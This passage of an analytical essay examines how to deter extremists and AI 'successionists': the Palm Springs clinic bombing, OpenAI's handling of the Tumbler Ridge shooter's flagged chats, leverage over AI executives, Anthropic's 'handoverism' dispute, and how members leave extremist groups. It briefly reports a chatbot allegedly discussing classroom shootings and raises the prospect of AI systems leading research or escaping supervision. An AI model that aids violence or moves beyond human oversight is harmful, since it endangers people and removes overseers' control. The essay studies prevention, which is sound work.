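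The U.S. Department of Justice attributes the attack to promortalism and antinatalism, and says Bartkus believed that nobody should be born without their consent and that not existing is best. Destroying one clinic would hardly bring human extinction closer, so he probably chose it as a symbol.

Bartkus had written about his plans, and a Fox News headline refers to "chilling online posts before attack". A website and an audio recording linked to him explained why he had chosen a fertility clinic, and the website mentioned the recent death of a close friend. It is unclear whether anyone who could have stopped him saw this material in time.

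Bartkus also had help. Ding and colleagues report that he met Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington State, in fringe online forums where both opposed human procreation. According to the Los Angeles Times, prosecutors accused Park of sending Bartkus about 180 pounds of an explosive ingredient in January and paying for another 90 pounds shortly before the attack. Park also spent two weeks at Bartkus's home, where officials said the two ran experiments in the garage. NBC Palm Springs' *New Details Emerge About Second Suspect in Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) reports that, according to the US attorney, Park had tried to recruit others online.

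Investigators found that the preparations involved an AI chatbot, but news reports differ on who used it. Fox News says Park did. The Los Angeles Times describes Bartkus doing research three days before Park arrived, and other outlets reported that Bartkus used a chatbot for that research. None of this shows that the two men needed a chatbot, since they could have found information elsewhere.

Park went to Europe after the bombing. When Polish authorities confronted him, he tried to harm himself. Poland deported him, and US agents arrested him in New York on June 3. Prosecutors charged him with providing material support to terrorists, but he died in custody later that month, so no court tried the allegations.

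Bartkus carried out the attack alone, but stricter definitions of a lone actor exclude anyone who had direct help with preparations. Leakage can prevent an attack only if it reaches someone who objects, but if the allegations are true, the person who knew most about his plans was helping him.

The threat of prison could not have deterred Bartkus once he had decided to die. Park may have been easier to deter. He stayed away from the attack and left the country after it, which suggests he wanted to avoid arrest. But he also tried to harm himself, so it is hard to be sure what he feared.

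### Telling a chatbot

A person who confides in a chatbot may not tell any human. But if a company runs the chatbot on its own computers, its software can flag the conversation and its staff can read it.

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged ChatGPT conversations in which Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. This description of the review comes from the Wall Street Journal, as retold in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs.

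OpenAI banned the account. It later said it had considered telling the police, but the activity had not met its threshold at the time, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (1130 NewsRadio, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*).

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then killed herself. Six of the victims were under 14. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. It did not discover until after police announced her name that she had evaded the ban with a second account, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

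Nobody knows whether a report in June would have saved lives. Police had already visited her home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report about violent conversations would have given them a strong reason to check again, more than seven months before the attack, with time to talk to her family.

OpenAI announced changes on February 26. Its vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, said it would now refer the same account to the police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. The changes therefore extend reporting to some users whose plans do not seem imminent. But British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that it had failed to warn the police and had never delivered the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats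 Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

The conversations are still in dispute. In September British Columbia's attorney general said she was shocked by an article describing alleged exchanges in which the chatbot discussed shooting people in a classroom, according to The Canadian Press (2026). The next month OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, The Canadian Press also reported. Without a fuller record, outsiders cannot easily judge how clear the warning was in June 2025.

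The old threshold would have been too high for a threat assessment team, which tries to step in well before an attack is imminent. But a team can interview relatives and find out whether a person owns guns, while a chatbot company usually has only the conversations, so it can't easily tell a plan from a fantasy or a draft of a crime novel. Companies could send uncertain cases to a trained team that could make discreet inquiries, and keep emergency calls to the police for immediate danger.

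### Changing course before an attack

Threat assessment mostly detects people rather than deterring them. A committed attacker who learns that friends and chatbot companies report threats will probably say less to both. That could deter an attack only if the person needed help from friends or a chatbot and gave up without it.

An early approach is more likely to work with someone who is still undecided. A police visit may raise the perceived chance of punishment, but treatment, help getting out of debt or reconciliation with family gives the person a better option. These offers can matter to someone who doesn't fear prison, and a person who uses last-resort language may not see any other way out.

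They may matter most to people who want to die. Bartkus's website mentioned a friend's death, and someone who noticed his grief might have been able to get him help without first persuading him that life is worth living. This is speculation about one man, and suicide prevention would do little for someone who was firmly convinced that humanity should end but did not want to die. Guldimann and Meloy also stress that violence caused partly by mental illness needs different treatment from violence rooted in long-held beliefs.

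Teams can rarely show that they succeeded, because a person who calms down after an interview and never attacks anyone may never have intended to. Their failures are much easier to see. The teenager who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in 2024 had been referred to government prevention programs three times, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*. Several people had noticed the danger and reported it, but a government review later found that officials had closed his case too early and had paid too much attention to his lack of a clear ideology.

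### False alarms, privacy and silence

If the survey's 12.8 percent held for a chatbot with a million users, 128,000 of them would at some time have expressed a desire to hurt others, though not necessarily to the chatbot. As with screening AI company staff, almost everyone flagged would be harmless. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues warn that overestimating risk can lead to needless surveillance, stigma and harmful interventions. An unexpected visit from armed police could also endanger a suicidal person.

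People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, so a company that reads conversations to look for potential killers can also learn about its users' illnesses, affairs and politics. A government might then ask the company for information that has nothing to do with threats. Narrow rules would reduce this danger. A company could require a human reviewer to find signs of intent or preparation before it reported anyone, and keep a record that an outside body could check. Under such rules, the company could report a user who asked how to get a gun into an AI laboratory, but not one who only argued that machines should inherit the Earth.

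The objection that reporting will drive people into silence is harder to answer. Someone in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have encouraged them to get help. A careful plotter can run an open-weight model at home, where no company can read the conversation, so reporting would mostly catch impulsive or confused people.

Impulsive and confused people can still kill, and not everyone who attracts a company's attention goes into hiding. After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, she opened another account there. Her case shows that a ban alone can leave a company knowing less about what a dangerous user is doing, and the police knowing nothing about it. It doesn't show how users would behave if they expected the company to call the police, because she may not have known that anyone had considered doing so.

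## Technologists who favour replacement and the institutions they depend on

A person who wants to build humanity's successor needs chips, electricity, skilled colleagues and outside money to train a frontier model, whereas someone who wants to bomb a clinic may need only a garage and a supplier. Successionists and accelerationists in companies, universities and investment firms therefore depend on many people who don't share their hopes.

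The successionists quoted earlier have not proposed violence, but someone who wouldn't much mind losing control of an AI system might take risks with it that others wouldn't, such as releasing a model that had failed its safety tests. Institutions could deter that if the person would lose something by doing so.

### What the institutions control

| What a technologist could lose | Who controls it | Who can most easily do without it |
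|---|---|---|
| A job | Employers, boards, universities | Founders who control the votes, and people who are already rich |
| Funding | Investors, lenders, research funders | Anyone able to pay for the work alone |
| Compute | Chip makers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers | Theorists and people working with small models |
| Reputation | Colleagues, customers, journalists, the public | People whose admirers share the view |
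| Share value | Investors, and customers through what they spend | People who own no shares or don't care about wealth |
| Licenses and permits | National regulators, local governments | People whose work needs no permit |
| Liberty | Prosecutors and courts | Nobody, but only a crime puts it at risk |

An institution has leverage over the technologists who rely on it only if its support depends on how they behave. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their community and 77 percent worried that such centers would raise electricity costs. Local governments that refuse permits for these reasons can make compute scarcer, but they hurt careful developers as much as reckless ones and give neither a reason to change. A chip maker that sold only to companies with independent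 safety tests would give developers a reason to behave differently.

Employees also have some leverage over their bosses. By March 2026, only two of Elon Musk's 11 xAI co-founders remained and a major project had stalled, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn't built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nothing suggests that they left over his views on humanity's future, but even Musk needs people who can build models. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Signing a petition takes much less resolve than resigning, but an executive who expected even a tenth of the signatories to resign over a reckless release would have a reason to delay it.

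### The dispute of November 2026

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, which made its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answerable to public shareholders as well as to customers, staff and regulators. A week later he publicly rejected a view that journalists had linked to the company, which makes the episode a useful test of institutional pressure. However, the view concerned handover, which humanity survives, rather than extinction.

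The subject was already attracting attention. Three days before the listing, the investor Bill Gurley said on X that everyone thinking about AI should learn the word "handoverism", according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

In an Axios article published on November 25, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that many people at Anthropic want superintelligent AI to take over some decisions from humans. Mills reported that some employees thought people should in many cases hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. They reasoned that once an AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational or even unethical. Mills also described an old company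 slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that imagined a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day, writing that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. That phrase is stronger than the view Mills had attributed to Anthropic's staff, since someone could let an AI make some decisions without giving up free will. But Amodei also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*), and Castro reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination.

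He took a more mixed view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also said society might need to slow some uses of AI to protect jobs, and to limit how independently AI builds its successors.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to 'surrender' to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his own earlier remarks. In a February interview with The New York Times, he had said that people would really want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". His distinction between governing and doing tasks covers an AI that diagnoses a patient, but it less clearly covers his 2024 prediction that AI systems would lead research and order humans around. Axios stood by its report.

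### Did the listing cause the denial?

Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO-day price on the day Amodei replied, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The timing does not show that he was trying to calm investors. He was answering an article published that morning, and the head of a private company might have done the same. He may also have wanted to respond to rivals, whom he accused of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", or to correct what he thought was a mistake.

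One test of the explanation is whether Amodei had said anything different before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the denial matches Amodei's earlier public statements, and doubts that the slide, which dates from 2023, ever went through full corporate approval. If that is right, the listing did not change his public position, though it could have made him state it more forcefully. Anthropic was also seeking customers and investors long before it sold shares to the public, so he was already under some pressure when he made the older statements.

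In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, posted on the forum LessWrong on December 5, 2026, Connor Williams argues that it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover, given his writing and the much more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. Williams also notes that handover is mainstream among effective altruists, whose movement is influential at Anthropic, but extremely unpopular with the public.

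The colleagues' statements are relevant to what Anthropic might do, but they are weaker evidence of what Amodei believes. According to Parekh, Amodei's co-founder Tom Brown has said he expects a "handoff", though that doesn't mean he wants one. The public's hostility would give a secret supporter a motive to lie, but a sincere opponent would have just as much reason to speak up. Williams's argument is therefore grounds for suspicion but falls well short of proof.

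There is better evidence that reputation affects how the industry talks. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions to AI because they fear it will feed a public backlash. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer in exchange for all human control would be "a terrible sales pitch". Both objections are at least partly about how the idea sounds to other people.

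### Speech, conduct and belief

Pressure from investors may stop an AI executive who favors handover from saying so. It may also stop her from acting on the view. For example, she might keep a person in charge of decisions she would have given to an AI. Or it may change her mind. Any of these can happen without the others, and a public denial is direct evidence only that she has stopped voicing the view.

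How much a denial reveals depends on who else would make it. Suppose outsiders think there is a 40 percent chance that the executive favors handover. Under heavy pressure, 90 percent of executives who favored it would deny it, and so would all those who opposed it. After her denial, the chance that she favors it is

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1) = 37.5 percent.

The denial has barely changed the estimate. Suppose instead that she gives an outside body the power to halt her company's training runs, which 60 percent of opponents but only 10 percent of supporters would do. The chance that she favors handover then falls from 40 percent to 10 percent. Strong pressure to say something makes saying it weaker evidence of a person's views, but an action that supporters would be reluctant to take is still informative.

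By this standard, Amodei's conduct is debatable. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), and it is speeding up work on the next model. That is consistent with his distinction, since writing code is not governing. In September he told CBS that he would consider "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments, but that it would take years. Lovely's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a powerful technology at all, and that Amodei has already made this choice for everyone.

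Some critics ignore what Anthropic says and infer its plans from what it does. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers a plan to race to the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for safety research, and then resume. That plan is equally consistent with welcoming a handover to AI and with dreading that a rival will get there first. Conduct matters more than speech because it puts other people at risk, but it is a poor guide to belief.

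Mowshowitz suggests that the denials may also be sincere but change nothing. He thinks most AI leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan for superintelligent AI. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad as handover, which is not to build superintelligent AI. An executive could oppose handover in every interview and still bring it about by building systems that nobody can supervise.

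Even an insincere denial can have some effect on conduct, however. Staff, customers and journalists can now quote Amodei's words back to him if Anthropic ever proposes to let an AI govern. The danger is that people who expect trouble for voicing a view will share it only with friends, and regulators and shareholders mostly won't hear it. Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of humans getting out of AI's way often came up at researchers' dinners and parties, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

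### When institutions reward speed

Institutional pressure can also encourage successionists. A company racing its rivals will promote one who works fast, and may never ask about his motives. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that organizations converge on bringing advanced AI about faster "no matter what the original goal". If so, the people at risk of losing their jobs are mainly those who want to slow down.

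Musk told xAI's staff in February that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). No court has yet decided the claim.

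Customers can push the same way. The US Defense Department moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work elsewhere after a dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of the company's models, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Large customers clearly have leverage over AI companies, but Anthropic lost this work in a dispute over restrictions it wanted to keep.

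These cases show that institutions don't automatically favor caution, but don't rule out that they could. Teslo, also quoted by Mowshowitz, says that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. A limit that applied to every company would remove the main reason for punishing employees who ask for one.

### Money and voting control

The other objection is that the most influential people are the least vulnerable to financial loss. Parekh estimates that Brown's share of Anthropic is probably worth more than $20 billion since the listing. A fall of 90 percent would still leave him with $2 billion, so he can't be credibly threatened with poverty. Going public can make a company more sensitive to public opinion while making its founders rich enough that they no longer need to work.

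Voting control can also free these technologists from shareholders. Many technology companies give founders shares with extra votes, so other investors can sell their shares but can't remove the founders. Anthropic has a different arrangement, announced in 2023, under which a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company would gain the power to choose most of its board. The trust could protect a cautious decision from impatient investors, but it would also leave investors with less power over a reckless one.

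Musk, Larry Page, Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella have very different institutional ties that they could lose. Only Musk runs a company that trains frontier models. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and according to filings from before the merger, he held more than three-quarters of SpaceX's votes, so shareholders would struggle to dismiss him. But SpaceX needs launch licenses, radio spectrum and government contracts, which gives the US government a lot of leverage over him. The government also relies on his rockets, so cutting him off would hurt it too. Public disapproval has not kept him quiet. His post calling humanity a "biological bootloader" had more than five million views, and Mills reports that he has recently repeated his old comparison of humans under superintelligence to pet Labradors.

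Page stopped running Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019, but in 2025 he was still on its board, and he and his co-founder Sergey Brin together held just over half of the votes. Nobody has much hold over him through a salary or outside funding. His reported successionist remarks were private, so there is little public speech to deter. But his influence depends on Alphabet, which has to consider its customers, employees and regulators.

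Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta, and his main ties are to his university, his colleagues and research funders. These ties have not made him hide his views on succession. He was already posting them on X when he received the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, in March 2025, which suggests that people in his field were willing to separate his science from those views. He later discussed them on the record with the Wall Street Journal. Threatening his post would punish lawful speech and do little to slow AI development, since he does not decide when any leading company releases a model.

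Faggella runs a market research business and needs clients, guests and an audience. He has no frontier model and no company with a high share price. A boycott could hurt him more easily than it could hurt Page. But he is known largely for his "worthy successor" project, so publicity that would embarrass an AI company could help him.

The people with the most power over frontier AI are therefore not the easiest to pressure. With Musk and Page, threatening their companies would probably work better than threatening them personally. Even a founder who can't be outvoted needs chips, electricity and engineers, and a successionist founder would value these for building a successor as well as for making a profit.

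The US Constitution also limits how governments can use these ties. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. A regulator therefore could not lawfully coerce a bank into dropping Faggella over his essays, though private clients could still choose to leave him.

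### What the law can reach

Governments have stronger powers over what companies do. These are the main ones in late 2026, apart from ordinary criminal law:

| Law | What can trigger it | What the company faces | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | Orders to reduce risks or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines require intent or negligence |
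| California's frontier AI law | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, failing to report serious incidents, or misleading the public about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation | Mostly no, but there is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| US securities law | False or misleading statements that matter to investors | Damages, penalties and lawsuits | Not for a company's errors in its listing documents; fraud claims generally require intent or recklessness |
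| US consumer-protection law | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Demands for documents and testimony, then orders and sometimes penalties | Not needed to show deception |

These laws apply whether or not an executive hopes that machines will replace humanity. Where intent matters, the relevant intent is the company's intent to break a rule or mislead someone. A successionist is therefore treated like any other executive, and is at legal risk only for breaking the rules. This is a strength, because regulators don't have to establish what executives believe and have no reason to police their opinions.

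Stated beliefs could still become evidence against the people who hold them. If an executive ignored a failed safety test and wrote to a colleague that losing control of the model would be no great tragedy, a regulator could use the message to argue that the violation was deliberate. Investors might also sue if a company had promised them human oversight while its leaders planned to remove it. These legal risks give executives a reason to behave carefully, but also to avoid putting such views in writing.

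Some of these penalties would deter much more than others. A million-dollar penalty is trivial to a company worth hundreds of billions, and a founder who cared more about creating a successor to humanity than about profit might accept even a fine of 3 percent of turnover as a cost of the project. Withdrawing a model from the European market is a more serious threat to such a founder, because it would cut the income that pays for the next model.

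Companies can also try to change the laws that bind them. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden a good deal of state law, though it was stronger in some ways than the bill it was based on. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed going much further by banning AI models that exceed human capabilities, a ban that would apply whatever the developer's motive.

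Existing laws also have a gap. The EU's rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and it is less certain that they cover a model a company uses only for its own research. A developer who wanted AI to replace humans and feared regulators would therefore have a reason to keep the most powerful system inside the company. The engineers working on it would then be the first people able to object.

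## Discrediting the belief and helping members leave

An engineer on a dangerous project will object only if something about it troubles her, and a believer may not be troubled. Delegitimization tries to change that by weakening the moral or doctrinal case for an act. It can deter someone who needs the approval of others, such as recruits, donors or clergy, and expects to lose it by going ahead. Sin lists popularity, religious legitimacy and prestige among the things a government can target in a violent group.

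Someone who succeeds would escape prison but could still be disgraced in the eyes of any survivors they care about. A person who starts to doubt that the act is right will also value success less, an effect the threat of prison cannot have.

### Al-Qaeda's need for approval

Long and Wilner (2014) argue in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida* that al-Qaeda recruits people through an overarching story about the world, and that the United States and its allies can weaken this story by attacking the ideological motives behind it. For example, a man who doesn't fear death may still fear that God will not count him as a martyr.

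Al-Qaeda's leaders worried about losing support, but Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led the group's branch in Iraq, apparently didn't fear this enough to stop killing Muslim civilians. He killed many of them and largely ignored Ayman al-Zawahiri's advice to be more careful. *Crushed in the Shadows* (Brahimi, 2010) describes a second letter from the leadership, which warned him "against all acts that alienate" and called Islamic theologians "the keys to the Muslim community". Zarqawi went on killing civilians until an American air strike killed him in June 2006.

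In *Al Qaeda's Sharia Crisis*, Kamolnick (2013) argues that the most productive way to discredit al-Qaeda's mass killings is to use the Islamic law of war, which militants accept. A critic who agrees that armed jihad is sometimes lawful can show that al-Qaeda broke the rules of jihad, and is harder for militants to dismiss than a critic who rejects jihad altogether.

### The Gamaa Islamiyya's renunciation

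The Gamaa Islamiyya, or Islamic Group, fought the Egyptian state in the early 1990s in what MERIP's *What Does the Gama'a Islamiyya Want Now?* (2010) calls a low-grade civil war. Its jailed leaders announced a ceasefire in July 1997. That November, gunmen from the group killed 62 people, most of them foreign tourists, at a temple in Luxor. The leaders kept to the ceasefire, and the group's campaign of violence ended.

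They then explained the decision in a series of books. In two books in 2003, they renounced violence altogether, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Leading Egyptian Jihadist Sayyid Imam Renounces Violence*. The leaders also criticized al-Qaeda. One of them, Isam Dirbalah, accused it of putting "the logic of challenge" ahead of any calculation of what a jihad could achieve, as quoted in Kamolnick's *The Egyptian Islamic Group's Critique of Al-Qaeda's Interpretation of Jihad*.

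The new doctrine probably didn't cause the ceasefire, because most of the books appeared years after it. By 1997 the state had jailed thousands of members and the group was losing. The state later released many of them as the group's leaders moved towards reconciliation. The books may still have helped by letting members stop fighting without feeling that they had betrayed their faith.

It is less clear that such books influence anyone outside the group. In 2007 Sayyid Imam, whose earlier writings al-Qaeda had used to justify terrorism, published his own renunciation from an Egyptian prison. Zawahiri took it seriously enough to write a long reply. The next year a US official said al-Qaeda was "imploding", but Aftergood (2008) thought it very unlikely that the group would collapse soon. Field (2016) quotes an Egyptian scholar who said Imam was no longer an influential thinker among jihadists.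 Brandeis University (2009) reported continuing disagreement about whether such revisions could reduce violence or sway new recruits. A few years later the Islamic State, which was even more brutal than al-Qaeda, attracted tens of thousands of foreign recruits.

### Arguing with successionists on their own terms

Successionism has no violent doctrine to discredit, but a critic could try to show its supporters that a rushed or forced replacement would fail by their own standards. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that supporters often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, although their argument depends on the much stronger claim that the forms likely to happen by default are good.

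One way to challenge the belief is to question whether the successor would be conscious. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines one future in which AIs make art, argue about politics and remember humanity fondly, and another in which an unconscious machine turns the galaxy into paperclips and erases every record of human history. He expects something in between by default, and warns that consciousness may accompany only a few of the useful ways to process information.

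Daniel Faggella already hopes for a conscious successor, so he could accept this argument without giving up his view. It would have little effect on Guillaume Verdon, whose principle favors whatever captures energy best. Others might call it prejudice against machines. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* also warns against flatly denying that AIs could matter morally, because that position is unsound and AIs will argue against it. A critic could more easily defend the claim that nobody yet knows how to tell whether AIs matter morally.

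A conscious successor might still have little of value. Alexander suggests that music may be an accidental product of the human brain, and that an AI built ruthlessly for one goal might have no music. Faggella could reply that he hopes for a being "above man as man is above rodents", whose interests we could no more judge than a rat could judge ours. But if we can't judge the successor, we also can't tell whether it is worthy, which is a reason not to hurry.

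In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) accepts that machines will surpass people in almost every way but asks why a superior being should therefore take over the cosmos. He adds that humans value and protect many less capable forms of life, while machines might not. A successionist could answer that humans have also wiped out many species.

The weakest premise seems to be that forcing replacement on people is acceptable. Alexander asks readers to imagine an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than we are, yet he bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. Richard Sutton would reply that AIs are more like our children, whom we guide until they "grow into their own beings". This comparison counters the objection that AIs are strangers, but it doesn't justify children killing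 their parents, and Sutton himself wants change to be voluntary.

Some successionists might say that replacing humans requires no force, because people will gradually hand over work, accept implants and have fewer children. Someone who believes this has no reason to attack anyone.

These arguments would be most credible coming from people who share the hope or used to. Shapiro says he once believed in replacement. Sutton or Faggella could say that a successor that took over through mass murder would be unworthy, and other successionists could not easily accuse them of prejudice against machines. Government officials would be much less credible, and an official campaign against a lawful opinion could make the people who hold it feel persecuted.

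Someone who welcomes extinction as an end to suffering would need to hear from different critics. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, but he objects to extinction brought about by killing people rather than by people choosing not to have children. An antinatalist who would ignore a priest might take his objection seriously. Nobody has tested whether any of these arguments would change what a dangerous person does.

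### Leaving without changing one's mind

Members can also stop taking part while keeping their beliefs. According to the Wilson Center, the psychologist John Horgan distinguishes *disengagement*, a change in behavior, from *deradicalization*, a change in belief. A successionist who left a violent group and went back to writing essays would have disengaged without deradicalizing, and the police could count that as a success.

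The best-known study of why people leave terrorist groups is *Why they leave* (2017), for which Altier, Boyle and colleagues read 87 autobiographies by former members. The books appeared between 1912 and 2011 and covered 185 periods of involvement and 170 departures, according to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*. The researchers compared people who chose to leave with people who left involuntarily, for example because they went to prison.

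The researchers sorted the reasons into push factors, which make life in the group worse, and pull factors, such as a job or a marriage, which make life outside more attractive. Push factors mattered more often. People left because they were disillusioned with the group's strategy, its leaders, other members or their own daily tasks, or because they were exhausted. Loss of faith in the ideology played some part in 29 percent of decisions to leave. *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release*, by two of the researchers, Altier and Boyle, says 16 percent of decisions were made because of that loss of faith.

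Fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the least common reasons people gave for leaving. This seems to be evidence against using threats, but memoir writers may not like to admit they were afraid, and the study could not include people who were too afraid to join. Horgan himself calls terrorist autobiographies "quite self-serving", according to University Times' *Prof urges research into why*. *Pathways Out of Violent Extremism* (2026), which draws on a different set of accounts, does list personal risks and consequences among the reasons for leaving.

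A group's own violence can drive members away. Most of the 27 former Islamic State members in *Suburban Bliss or Disillusionment* left because they thought it used excessive force and they could not cope with the effects. A group planning human extinction might lose members in the same way once the plan became real to them, but only those who had not already accepted everyone's death.

### What keeps members in

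Unhappy members often stay. To explain why, Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan, in *Turning away from terrorism*, borrow a model that psychologists first developed for personal relationships:

Commitment = Satisfaction − Alternatives + Investments.

Satisfaction is how far the benefits of membership, minus its drawbacks, exceed what the person expected. Alternatives are how good life outside the group looks to the person. Investments are whatever the person would lose by leaving, such as friends and years of effort. Threats against people who leave, and crimes that members have committed together, also help keep members in the group.

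Suppose an engineer in the AI group rates his satisfaction at 6, his alternatives at 5 and his investments at 4, so his commitment is 5. A quarrel with the founder cuts his satisfaction to 1, so his commitment falls to 0 and he may well leave. If he had already lost his outside friends and career, his alternatives might be only 1. The same quarrel would then leave his commitment at 4, and he would probably stay.

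A review of 52 studies with 11,582 participants strongly supported the model, but those studies mostly concerned relationships, jobs and similar commitments. Nobody has shown that the model predicts who will leave a terrorist group. It may still help explain why isolating members is so useful to a leader, and why a family that cuts off a member may make leaving harder.

### Aum after 1995

More than half of Aum Shinrikyo's 11,400 or so members in Japan left after the subway attack, and by about 2001 only around 1,000 remained. Its leaders were in custody, it had lost its legal status as a religious corporation, and it was bankrupt. The departures show that a terrible crime can discredit a group among its own members, but the organization's collapse would have driven many people out anyway.

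Other members stayed, and new ones joined. Aum's successor groups had 1,650 members in Japan in 2018, according to Taipei Times (2018), so at most about one in seven of the original members had stayed. Jiji Press' *Aum Shinrikyo Successors Continue to Gain New Young Members* reports that more than 860 people joined in the decade to 2023, and that 52 percent of them were in their twenties or younger. Many of these recruits would have been too young to remember the attack. Aleph, the largest successor, is believed to hide its name when it recruits.

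Since February 2000, Japan's security agency has monitored Aum's successor groups under a law written with Aum in mind. The agency can inspect their buildings, and the groups must report their members and assets. If a group does not comply, the authorities can restrict its use of buildings and its right to accept donations, as they have done to Aleph since 2023. The law thus combines the threat of restrictions with an offer to let members go on worshipping together if they accept inspection.

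Aum's successor groups have carried out no attack like those of the 1990s. Surveillance may be part of the reason, but they also lack Aum's money, chemists and weapons plants. Their beliefs have changed much less than their conduct. Aleph officially renounced its ties to Shoko Asahara in 2000, yet an agency investigator told reporters in 2018 that it still taught followers to see him as the supreme being. The investigator feared that some followers would act if they heard that Asahara wanted to bring down Japan. Japan executed Asahara that July.

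Such warnings deserve some caution, because the agency can keep the groups under surveillance only if it shows that they remain dangerous. In July 2025 the agency named Asahara's second son as Aleph's de facto leader, according to The Japan Times' *Son of executed Aum Shinrikyo founder identified as Aleph leader* (2025). He has since sued the government over an attempt to inspect his home and denies ever having been a member, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026).

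### When a prophecy fails

Events can discredit a belief without critics' help, but a famous study suggests that a failed prediction makes believers more devoted. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group undercover. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they wrote that when no flood came, the group announced that its goodness had saved the world and began eagerly seeking converts. Festinger attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the evidence.

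Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' newly available notes and found that the group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. Martin believed aliens had told her to spread the news, and one follower had sent the prophecy to editors and publishers.

The notes also show that Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", helped cause what he was studying. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and went outside. He asked a follower to help him with his doubts, and the man gave a passionate speech about keeping faith. Riecken then returned and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin did not write the message saying that the world had been spared until after this declaration.

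The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

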